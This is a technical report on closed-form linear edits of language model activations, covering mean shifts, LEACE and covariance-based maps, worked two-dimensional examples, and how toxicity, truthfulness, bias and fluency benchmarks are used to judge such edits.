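# Closed-Form Linear Edits of Language Model Activations from Preference Data

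## Activations, linear maps and the measures used to judge an edit

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers usually change a model's behavior by training it further, which alters its weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. Altering the intermediate numbers it produces while running takes less computation. In closed-form linear editing, a particularly simple version of this approach, a researcher collects examples of text people want and text they don't want, and records the intermediate numbers the model produces for each collection. The researcher uses these records to compute one matrix and one vector, then applies them to the model's intermediate numbers whenever it runs. Most of the experiments try to reduce toxic, biased or untruthful output.

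### Where an edit can go

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the token's vector, and normalisation steps control its scale. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

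An activation is the vector of numbers for one token at one layer. It can be the running vector or the output of an attention part, an MLP or a normalisation step, so an edit has many possible sites. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) compared several of them. In Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, one family of normalisation steps alone has 52 sites with 2,304 numbers each. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) edited only the last layer, once for every token the model generated. A last-layer edit acts directly on only the next token, while an edit in an early layer feeds into every layer above it and into the processing of later tokens.

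### The mathematics in two dimensions

The mean of a set of activations $h$ is $\mu = E[h]$, and their covariance is the matrix $\Sigma = E[hh^\top] - \mu\mu^\top$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Let the source set (from dispreferred text) be (0,1), (2,1), (2,3), (4,3) and the target set (from preferred text) be (4,6), (6,6), (5,5), (5,7). Then

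$$\mu_s = (2,2),\quad \Sigma_s = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu_t = (5,6),\quad \Sigma_t = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The source cloud is wide and tilted, the target cloud small and round.

An affine map has the form $f(h) = Wh + b$, with a fixed matrix $W$ and a fixed vector $b$. The simplest useful one is the mean shift, where $W$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $b = \mu_t - \mu_s = (3,4)$. It moves the source points to (3,5), (5,5), (5,7) and (7,7). Their mean is now (5,6), the same as the target's, but their covariance is still $\Sigma_s$. Changing the covariance requires a different $W$. Applying two affine maps in sequence gives another affine map, so an engineer can merge an edit of fixed strength into the weights of a linear layer just before it, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

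Orthogonal projection removes a direction from an activation instead of moving the activation along it. For a unit vector $u$, the map $h \mapsto h - (u\cdot h)\,u$ removes the component of $h$ along $u$ and keeps the rest. Suppose $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the direction from the source mean to the target mean. The point (4,3) has a component of 4.8 along $u$ and lands on (1.12, −0.84). Both means land on (0.32, −0.24). Projection therefore gives the two sets the same mean without making the source resemble the original target.

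Cross-covariance extends covariance to two different random vectors. It is the matrix $\Sigma_{XY} = E[XY^\top] - \mu_X\mu_Y^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the covariance between coordinate $i$ of $X$ and coordinate $j$ of $Y$. If $Y$ is a label, 1 for target and 0 for source, the matrix has one column, which points along the difference of means. In the example, with equally many target and source points, that column is $\tfrac14(3,4) = (0.75, 1)$.

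The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix as $A = USV^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of $V$, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds their weights, largest first. The SVD of $\Sigma_s$ gives the direction (0.85, 0.53) with weight 2.62 and a perpendicular direction with weight 0.38, so most of the source cloud's spread is along the first direction. To get a subspace (the set of all linear combinations of a few directions), a researcher keeps the directions with the largest weights and drops the rest.

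### What "closed form" and "training-free" promise

"Closed form" here means that every quantity above is computed from averages, sums and standard decompositions. Finding $W$ and $b$ doesn't require gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of parameters by which neural networks learn. Most of the compute goes into running the examples through the model and recording activations, and the method uses significantly less compute than fine-tuning.

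"Training-free" is a looser claim. The examples still need labels, and for their toxicity edit Singh and colleagues used online comments that people had marked as toxic or not. Someone also has to choose where to apply the edit and how strongly. For their toxicity results, Rodríguez and colleagues ran a sweep and reported the best type of layer for each method, although they say that their method matches or beats its rivals without hyperparameter tuning, and full strength did work best in their main language-model tests. A closed-form map is also sometimes used with a component that has to be trained. In their bias experiments, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural classifier to select which activations to edit.

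### From word vectors to steering

The approach began with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional vectors learned from Google News text. In that space the difference "man minus woman" roughly equals "king minus queen", and it also roughly equals "computer programmer minus homemaker". They took ten pairs such as she/he and daughter/son, computed the difference vectors, and found that one direction explained most of the variance among them. Their "neutralize" step then subtracts from each word that ought to be gender-neutral its projection $w_B$ onto the gender subspace, and rescales what remains:

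$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - w_B}{\lVert w - w_B\rVert}.$$

The step leaves alone words such as "queen", which are gendered by definition.

Later researchers applied the idea to neural network activations and called it concept erasure. It seeks a small change after which no linear classifier can recover a concept. Erasure is poorly suited to reducing toxicity because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a model whose activations no longer separate toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text than before. The aim is to move activations in one direction, from toxic to non-toxic, which is usually called steering. In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition (ActAdd), which adds the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts. Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over a dataset of pairs, and Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention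 heads to raise scores on a truthfulness test. In the comparison by Rodríguez and colleagues, all these methods add a vector but differ in how they compute it and where they add it.

### Measuring toxicity

Researchers have to check whether an edit made the unwanted behaviour rarer and whether the model still works. For toxicity, the prompts usually come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which cut 100,000 sentences from web text in half. The model continues the first half, and a classifier scores the continuation. The original classifier was Perspective API, a commercial service that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. With 25 continuations per prompt, the "expected maximum toxicity" is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and the "toxicity probability" is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches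 0.5. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, scored 0.51 and 0.48 on these measures for prompts that were not themselves toxic.

The classifier, Perspective, is the least reliable part of this measure. When three of the paper's authors judged samples by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of human-written texts but only 80% of GPT-2's output, which is the kind of text an edited model produces. Gehman and colleagues also warn that such detectors rely on swearwords and slurs, and overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. An edit could therefore lower the score by making the model avoid certain words without making its text less hostile.

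Scores from different classifiers can't be compared directly either. When Rodríguez and colleagues graded continuations from unedited Gemma2-2B, a dedicated toxicity classifier flagged 4.2% of them and a language model acting as judge flagged 13.4%. New work can't avoid this problem, because Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

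### Measuring fluency

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

so a perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Papers on editing use perplexity in two ways. One is to let the edited model write and have another model score the result. Singh and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as the scorer and Rodríguez and colleagues used Mistral-7B, so their numbers are not comparable. Dull or repetitive text is easy to predict and can score well, so both papers also report how varied the output is. The other way is to measure how much the edit raises the model's perplexity on a fixed text, such as 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. This detects damage to the model's general predictions but doesn't test the text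 it generates, and an edit that doesn't affect predictions on encyclopedic prose will look harmless. The two measures can disagree. Activation addition on Gemma2-2B raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 13.98 to 14.69 but barely changed the perplexity of the model's own output.

### Measuring truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions, such as those about what happens if you smash a mirror. Work on editing mostly uses two multiple-choice scores, MC1 and MC2, which *LoFiT* (2024) defines. In MC1, each question has four or five answers, only one of them true, and the model earns the point only if it gives the true answer the highest log probability. In MC2, several answers can be true, and the score is their share of the total probability of all the listed answers. If the true answers add up to 0.03 and the false ones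 to 0.07, the model scores 30%.

Small models score low on MC1 before editing. Rodríguez and colleagues measured 21% for Gemma2-2B and 25% for Llama3-8B, about what guessing would give. Neither score measures what the model would write if asked the question. Free-form answers need separate grading. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, so they also grade how informative each answer is.

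A more awkward problem is that TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to six surface features of the answers, including negations, hedges and length. Without seeing the questions, it identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. A linear map computed from TruthfulQA answers could encode a tendency to open with a denial as easily as anything related to truth, and it would still improve scores on held-out questions from the same set.

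It is unclear how far this undermines published results, because Namjoo and colleagues audited a newer version of the benchmark with two answers per question, not MC1 or MC2. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, introduced that version because a model shown all the options at once can look for the odd one out. The creators found very similar performance on the old and new versions and concluded that past results are likely valid. When MC1 is computed from log probabilities, the model scores each answer separately and so can't compare the options to find the odd one out, but an answer's style can still affect its score.

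### Measuring bias and general ability

The Bias Benchmark for QA (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, *BBQ*, 2021) contains 58,492 questions. In a typical item, two people aged 78 and 22 are at a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The ambiguous form doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated form adds a sentence that identifies the person, sometimes against the stereotype. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) lists four measures: accuracy on each form, and a bias score for each form from −100 to 100, where values near zero mean little stereotyping. Accuracy on ambiguous items is not very informative by itself, because a model that always picks "unknown" gets all of them right and all of the disambiguated ones wrong. The benchmark covers stereotypes from the English-speaking United States and records only which option the model picks,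 so it doesn't measure bias in free-form writing.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the standard test of whether an edit has harmed a model's other abilities. It consists of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, usually asked after showing the model five solved examples. Unedited Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B answer 53% and 65% of them correctly. A drop after an edit suggests that the edit affected more than its target. A stable score is weaker evidence that it didn't, because each answer is a single token and an edit that makes the model ramble or repeat itself in long answers may not change the score.

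## From preference examples to means and covariances

In the two-dimensional example, the source and target sets were given. In practice, a researcher starts with labelled texts, reduces each one to a single vector, and usually has fewer texts than each vector has coordinates. These factors can affect an edit more than the choice of formula does.

### Paired, matched and unpaired examples

In paired data, each prompt has a preferred and a dispreferred answer. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, took pairs from HaluEval, a collection of user queries that each have a factual and a hallucinated response. For bias, they built pairs from BBQ questions. They ran each prompt through the model alone, with the preferred answer and with the dispreferred answer, which gave three activations per example.

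Matched sentences are a looser kind of pair, in which a toxic and a non-toxic sentence share an opening or a subject. The Jigsaw comments that Singh and colleagues used are unpaired, meaning that no toxic comment has a non-toxic counterpart. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) drew 2,000 comments labelled toxic from the same collection, and 2,000 with none of its six toxicity labels. Requiring the absence of all six labels kept comments that annotators had marked only as obscene or insulting out of the non-toxic target set.

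Means and covariances don't need pairs, because each describes a single set. The cross-covariance between activations and a label doesn't need them either. The cross-covariance between two sets of activations does. Take the eight points of the earlier example and pair source with target in the order listed. Then exchange the partners of the first two source points. The cross-covariance changes from

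$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

while both means and both covariances stay the same. Spectral editing depends on matrices of this kind, so it can't use unpaired comments unless someone first finds or writes partners for them.

Pairing also usually makes the estimate of the mean shift less noisy, even though the formula doesn't use the pairing. If a coordinate has variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$, and covariance $c$ between the two members of a pair, the difference of means over $n$ pairs has sampling variance $(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_t^2-2c)/n$. Two answers to the same question share a topic and many words, so $c$ is usually positive, which lowers this variance.

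The shared topic also cancels out of the difference. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of topic when it doesn't cancel. For each of ten concepts from a steering benchmark, the study used two equally large fitting sets, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic cluster. The steering vector was the concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concept means. On a scale from 0 to 2, it scored 0.565 when fitted on the balanced set and 0.306 when fitted on the skewed one, where it pointed mostly along the topic direction (cosine similarity 0.85). Manually removing that direction brought the score back to 0.583. The skew was severe and deliberate, but unpaired data can also be skewed in practice, since toxic comments are unlikely to have the same mix of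 topics as civil ones. Pairing doesn't remove differences that recur in most pairs, such as the negations in TruthfulQA's true answers, so these remain in the mean.

Developers of chat models usually use "preference data" differently, to mean a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. That choice can depend on helpfulness, tone or length, and the rejected answer may be acceptable. The Jigsaw annotators instead labelled individual comments for toxicity. In BBQ, the "preferred" answer is the correct one. HaluEval comes closest in form, but its responses differ in factuality rather than overall quality. Qiu and colleagues point out that truthfulness and bias, unlike style or fluency, provide the polarised examples their method requires. It is therefore unclear how well these formulas would work on ordinary rankings, where many pairs differ only slightly and for mixed reasons.

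### One vector per text

A text of 100 tokens yields 100 activations at every site. Storing all of them soon becomes impractical, so most methods pool them by keeping the last token's activation, the average, or the maximum of each coordinate.

Pooling changes the statistics. Suppose the four source points were two texts of two tokens each, (0,1), (2,1) and (2,3), (4,3). Their averages are (1,1) and (3,3). The mean is still (2,2), but the covariance has changed:

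$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging removes the variation within each text, and the resulting covariance matrix has no inverse. The last tokens, (2,1) and (4,3), have the same covariance but a different mean, (3,2). Average pooling therefore understates the spread of the tokens that will be edited, though it gives the right mean if the texts are about equally long. Last-token pooling can get both the mean and the spread wrong.

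Rodríguez and colleagues compared four rules on Gemma2-2B, using their coordinate-wise map at full strength:

| Pooling | Toxic continuations (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 4.17 | 53.1 |
| Minimum | 0.77 | 45.9 |
| Maximum | 1.80 | 47.0 |
| Last token | 0.47 | 48.5 |
| Average | 0.70 | 51.9 |

Using the last token and using the average give toxicity results that differ by hardly more than the spread between runs, but their MMLU scores differ by 3.4 points, more than ten times the spread. In the paper's main toxicity test on this model, replacing the coordinate-wise map with a plain mean shift changed MMLU by only 0.3 points. The maximum and minimum do badly on MMLU, perhaps because they combine extreme values from different tokens into a vector that no token had.

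Makarov compared pooling rules for the mean shift, also on Gemma2-2B. At strength 1, mean toxicity was almost the same for shifts fitted on text averages (0.089) and on individual tokens (0.092), as the arithmetic above would suggest, but lower for the last-token shift (0.067). At strength 3, the figures were 0.022, 0.025 and 0.008, in the same order. The last-token shift has a stronger effect at the same nominal strength, and the fluency of its output falls steeply beyond strength 3. Strengths are therefore not comparable between papers that use different pooling rules.

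A single position can also distort an average. In Granite-3.1-2B, a small IBM model, the activation vector for the first token of a text has a median length of 4,146 at layer 20, compared with 14.4 for the other tokens. When averaged over a 100-token comment, the first token would still contribute a vector of length 41. Makarov drops the first position before pooling.

### Fitting on last tokens, editing every token

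Singh and colleagues use the last token because the model reads left to right, so only the final position has the whole comment as context. But they apply the map at every generation step, mostly mid-sentence. They suggest this mismatch may be why their edits reduced toxicity less than the best existing methods did. Qiu and colleagues also fit on the last tokens of complete answers and edit every position of the prompt and completion.

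The harm from this mismatch depends on $W$ in the affine map $f(h) = \mu_t + W(h-\mu_s)$. A mean shift ($W = I$) adds the same vector, $\mu_t - \mu_s$, to every token's activation, though that vector may be too large or point the wrong way. Any other $W$ also rescales each token's deviation from $\mu_s$. A word in mid-sentence can deviate widely for reasons unrelated to toxicity, because $\mu_s$ is an average over last tokens. The further the word is from the fitting data, the larger the error.

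The MMLU losses in the table fit this account, but they could also arise because a map fitted on last tokens changes the activations more. Average pooling still leaves some mismatch, because people wrote the Jigsaw comments, while in Makarov's experiments the model generated the tokens at about three quarters of the edited positions with the edit active. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the last token of the prompt, which is at least the position from which the model begins its answer.

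### More coordinates than texts

In one set of experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences that contained a concept and 700 drawn from other concepts, with 2,304 coordinates per site. Subtracting the mean from 700 vectors makes them sum to zero, so at most 699 are linearly independent and the covariance matrix has rank at most 699. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 1,605 directions. The true variance there needn't be zero, since the sample contains no information about it. Inverting the matrix would require dividing by the zero estimates, so the inverse doesn't exist. The 700 vectors contain only 1.61 million numbers, fewer than the 2.66 million distinct entries in a symmetric matrix of this size.

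The same thing happens in two dimensions if the sample consists of just the first two source points, (0,1) and (2,1). Their covariance is

$$\hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which suggests that the second coordinate never varies.

The mean shift needs no covariance, and spectral editing needs an SVD but no inverse. Covariance matching does need an inverse, because its formula contains $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$, and Singh and colleagues assume in their derivation that both covariances have full rank. With more texts than coordinates, the inverse exists but may still be unreliable. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many texts as coordinates. Random matrix theory then predicts estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9, so the inverse would be almost twelve times too large in the worst direction.

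### What each remedy discards

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance and drops the rest, along with any part of the concept that lies in those low-variance directions. Singh and colleagues used it in their gender-bias experiments to cut the vectors of Llama2-7B from 4,096 coordinates to 768. The reduction was convenient in those experiments because a separate classifier took the reduced vectors as input. An edit during generation has to return a full vector to the model, so the dropped part must be added back unedited.

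Shrinkage keeps every direction and mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses the standard form on language model representations. For $d$ coordinates it is

$$\hat\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I ,$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the variances. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the two-point estimate above becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1, which has an inverse. But the full source cloud is tilted and this estimate isn't. *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026) makes the general point: classical shrinkage adjusts the variances and leaves the sample's directions exactly as they were, so it can't correct directions that the sample got wrong. It also deliberately understates real differences in variance, in return for less noise.

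*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) has the best direct comparison, though it inverts covariances to detect adversarial intent, not to edit activations. On Llama-8B, the detector's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, out of 100) was 61.3 with the raw inverse, 85.2 with only the diagonal, 86.0 with a small constant added to the diagonal (a "ridge"), and 86.3 with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which computes $\lambda$ from the data. With 100 examples, the scores were 52.1, 78.3, 81.7 and 79.6, in the same order. The paper recommends Ledoit-Wolf especially for small samples, although the ridge scored higher there. At least for detection, some correction is clearly essential, but the choice of correction matters much less.

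A pseudo-inverse inverts the non-zero variances and replaces the rest with zero. Its effect on unseen directions depends on the formula it is used in. Gaintseva and colleagues use one in a map of the form "identity plus a correction", so an unseen direction passes through unedited. In the covariance-matching formula, a pseudo-inverse would make $W$ send every unseen direction to zero. With 700 texts, the edit would replace at least 1,605 of the 2,304 dimensions of every activation with constants, which would probably ruin the generated text. Tiny non-zero variances are also a problem, since the pseudo-inverse inverts them in full unless the researcher sets a cut-off.

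Rodríguez and colleagues fit each coordinate separately instead of estimating a full covariance matrix. They estimate two numbers per coordinate from the 700 values in each set, and the standard error of each mean is about 4% of the coordinate's standard deviation. Their map for 52 sites takes 0.91 MB, while full matrices would take about 1.1 GB. However, the method ignores how coordinates vary together. In the example, the correlation between coordinates is 0.71 in the source and zero in the target, and no positive rescaling of each coordinate can change the source's correlation.

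Another option is to get more vectors. Makarov kept up to 16 tokens per comment, which turned 2,000 comments into about 30,000 vectors, enough in principle for an invertible covariance. Tokens from one comment resemble each other, though, so they provide less information than 30,000 independent examples would. Gaintseva and colleagues estimate the overall covariance of activations from 50,000 samples, since it needs no concept labels, and use only 1,000 for the cross-covariances with the concept labels. Covariance matching can't use this approach directly, because it needs separate covariances for the source and target sets.

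### How many examples are enough

Rodríguez and colleagues, citing earlier steering work, say that a few hundred sentences are enough for simple edits such as the mean shift. Qiu and colleagues report that spectral editing produces a noticeable improvement with only 25 demonstrations.

Refitting an edit on part of the same data makes it look more stable than it is. Makarov calculates the effect for a mean of $N$ points with variance $v$. The mean of an 80% subsample differs from the full-sample mean with variance $0.25\,v/N$, while the means of two independent samples differ with variance $2v/N$, so new data moves the mean about 2.8 times as far. By this estimate, a fresh sample of 2,000 comments per class would move the shift about as far as compressing the model's weights to four bits did, which was 11 to 13% of the shift's length.

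No comparable figure exists for a full covariance matrix in an edit. For the matrix to have full rank, each set needs at least one more text than there are coordinates, and a stable inverse without any correction would need several times that many.

A vector depends on how the examples are written, even once adding more examples no longer changes it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted mean-difference vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat with seven kinds of prompt. For the same behaviour, different kinds of prompt gave clearly different directions, but these steered about equally well.

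## Shifting the average: the smallest edit that equalises two class means

Estimating a mean takes far fewer examples than estimating a covariance matrix, so it is worth knowing how much an edit can achieve by changing only the means. Much of the answer comes from a theorem about linear classifiers in research on concept erasure.

### Equal means and linear classifiers

Let $h$ be an activation and $Z$ its label, 1 for target and 0 for source. A linear predictor computes a score $\eta(h) = w\cdot h + a$, and a loss function measures how poorly that score matches the label. If $w = 0$, the predictor is constant, giving every activation the same score. Affine guardedness means that, for every convex loss (such as cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises), no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved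 in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the two classes have the same mean.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, $w\cdot\mu_{\text{class}} + a$. If the class means are equal, both classes have the same average score, so a constant predictor that outputs this score does at least as well as the linear one.

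For the other direction, suppose the best linear predictor under cross-entropy is the constant one, which gives every activation the probability $p$, the share of target examples. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $w$ must then be zero at $w = 0$. That derivative is

$$E[(p - Z)\,h] = p\,(\mu - \mu_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of both sets together. It vanishes only if $\mu_t = \mu$, and then $\mu_s = \mu$ as well.

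The theorem is about loss, and a linear classifier can still have better-than-chance accuracy when the class means are equal. After the mean shift in the earlier example, the source points (3,5), (5,5), (5,7), (7,7) have the same mean as the target. The line $x_1 + x_2 = 13$ separates (7,7) from the other seven points, so a classifier that labels only that side "source" gets five of the eight points right. Logistic regression would not produce this line, because its best fit is constant.

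He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee covers only the sample used to estimate the means, not new data. They also show that equal overall means can hide unequal means within subgroups. After they edited chest X-ray embeddings to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, toxic and civil comments could have equal overall means and still be easy to separate within a single topic.

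### LEACE and its slanted projection

Replacing every activation with zero satisfies guardedness and destroys the model. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the affine map $f$ that equalises the means with the smallest average squared change, $E\lVert f(h) - h\rVert^2$. Their solution, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), is

$$f(h) = h - Q^{+} P\, Q\,(h - \mu), \qquad Q = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}.$$

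Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both sets together, $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $Q\Sigma_{hZ}$, where $\Sigma_{hZ}$ is the cross-covariance between activations and label. The correction term, read from right to left, subtracts the mean, rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 ("whitening"), picks out the part that correlates with the label, and undoes the rescaling.

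With two classes and an invertible $\Sigma$, this simplifies. Write $\delta = \mu_t - \mu_s$. Then

$$f(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

LEACE moves every activation parallel to $\delta$, by a distance that depends on the activation's component along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. These two directions generally differ, so LEACE is usually an oblique projection rather than an orthogonal one, for which they would coincide.

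An oblique projection can move the points less than an orthogonal one because guardedness requires only that the map send $\delta$ to zero, and doesn't fix where the points land. Belrose and colleagues give an example with (1,2) and (−1,0) in one class and (1,0) and (−1,−2) in the other. The class means are (0,1) and (0,−1), so $\delta$ is vertical. An orthogonal projection moves every point onto the horizontal axis, with an average squared movement of 2. LEACE moves each point by 1 onto the diagonal $x_2 = x_1$, so the average squared movement is 1. The first coordinate contains no information about the class, but it predicts part of the second coordinate, and LEACE keeps that part.

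Steering papers often use the plain orthogonal projection from the start of this report. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that it coincides with LEACE when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. When these conditions fail, as they do for real activations, the projection still equalises the class means but usually changes the activations more than necessary.

The difference can be large. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (no, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method based on orthogonal projection. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. The orthogonal method also lacks LEACE's constant term, so the oblique angle may not explain the whole gap. Oblique projections can also lengthen a vector. In the four-point example,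 (1,0) becomes (1,1). At certain layers of some models, repeated lengthening made the activations diverge until the computation failed, and Belrose and colleagues had to blend in some of the orthogonal projection to prevent this.

### Why erasing toxicity is not enough

LEACE keeps the overall mean fixed and moves both class means to it. In the two-dimensional example, the source mean moves from (2,2) to (3.5,4), and the target mean moves from (5,6) to the same point. The non-toxic activations move halfway towards the toxic ones. If nine tenths of the fitting examples were toxic, the non-toxic activations would move nine tenths of the way.

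Singh and colleagues warned that erasure might make a model more toxic, though they didn't test this. This geometry is consistent with their warning, because the edit removes a linear cue the model may have been using to avoid toxic words and does nothing else to make those words less likely.

For gender bias, the edit is meant to remove the distinction. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT, an older Google language model, produces for short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession from these vectors fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between its true positive rates for women and men shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. Equal means across all biographies don't imply equal means within each profession, so the refitted classifier may have used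 the differences that remained within professions. A language model's upper layers stay frozen during an edit, so the result without refitting is probably the closer analogy.

Subtracting the component twice, instead of once, reflects the activations and swaps the two class means. This sends toxic activations to the non-toxic side, but also sends non-toxic activations to the toxic side. Gaintseva and colleagues showed this problem in the image generator SDXL by switching "horse" to "motorcycle". On prompts that asked for a motorcycle, the LEACE version of the swap lowered the score for motorcycle content from 70.7 to 53.3 and raised the score for horses from 51.8 to 67.6.

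Their own method, MidSteer, treats the two concepts as separate labels within a larger dataset. It requires the edited activations' cross-covariance with the first label to equal the original activations' cross-covariance with the second. The motorcycle score stayed at 70.7. In a test that switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer reduced average toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.371 to 0.281, while the better of two reported settings of the swap reduced it to 0.344.

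### Deriving the mean shift

Singh and colleagues construct a one-way edit more directly, by moving only the source activations. The map is $f(h) = Wh + b$ for a source activation and $f(h) = h$ for a target activation. Their Proposition 4.1 gives the $W$ and $b$ that minimise $E\lVert f(h) - h\rVert^2$ while giving both sets the same mean after the edit. They derive the solution with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same answer.

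1. Target activations don't move, so they contribute nothing to the cost. Only the average over the source set matters.
2. The target mean stays at $\mu_t$, so the edited source mean has to equal it: $W\mu_s + b = \mu_t$. This determines $b = \mu_t - W\mu_s$ once $W$ is known.
3. Substituting $b$, the movement of a source activation is
$$f(h) - h = (\mu_t - \mu_s) + (W - I)(h - \mu_s).$$
4. The first term is constant and the second averages to zero over the source set, so the cross term disappears from the average squared length:
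$$E\lVert f(h)-h\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu_t-\mu_s\rVert^2 + E\lVert (W-I)(h-\mu_s)\rVert^2 .$$
5. No choice of $W$ affects the first part. The second part can't be negative, and it is zero when $W = I$.

The smallest edit is therefore the translation $f(h) = h + \mu_t - \mu_s$. No function, affine or nonlinear, can equalise the means with a smaller edit, because the average movement must be $\mu_t - \mu_s$ and the average squared movement is at least the square of the average movement.

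If the source covariance has full rank, $W = I$ is the only solution. With 700 texts and 2,304 coordinates, it doesn't have full rank, and other solutions exist because changing $W$ in directions where the sample doesn't vary doesn't affect the measured size of the edit. The identity is the safe choice because new activations will vary in those directions.

"Smallest" depends on which activations may move. EleutherAI, the research group where Belrose led the work on LEACE, derived another case in a 2023 blog post, *Least-squares concept erasure with oracle concept labels*. If the label of every activation is known and both sets may move, the cheapest way to equalise the means of equally large sets is to shift each by half the gap. For the eight points of the two-dimensional example, the costs are:

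| Edit | Which points move | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap each way | Both sets | 6.25 |
| LEACE | Both sets | 7.42 |
| Orthogonal projection, centred on the overall mean | Both sets | 7.66 |
| Mean shift | Source only | 12.5 |

Shifting only the toxic activations requires an edit twice as large as shifting both classes to a shared mean at the midpoint. For toxicity, the larger edit is the better choice because no one wants the activations centred on that midpoint.

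### Steering vectors and the free multiplier

Researchers were adding mean differences to activations before Singh and colleagues published this derivation. In contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced, the vector comes from hundreds of contrast pairs, and the edit adds it at every position after the prompt:

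$$h \mapsto h + \alpha\,(\mu_t - \mu_s).$$

This is the mean shift with a free multiplier $\alpha$. The constraint in the proposition fixes $\alpha = 1$, because the edited source mean $\mu_s + \alpha\delta$ equals $\mu_t$ only at that value. At $\alpha = 0.5$, half the gap remains. At $\alpha = 3$, the source mean in the example moves to (11,14), which overshoots the target mean by twice the original gap, and the squared movement is nine times as large as at $\alpha = 1$.

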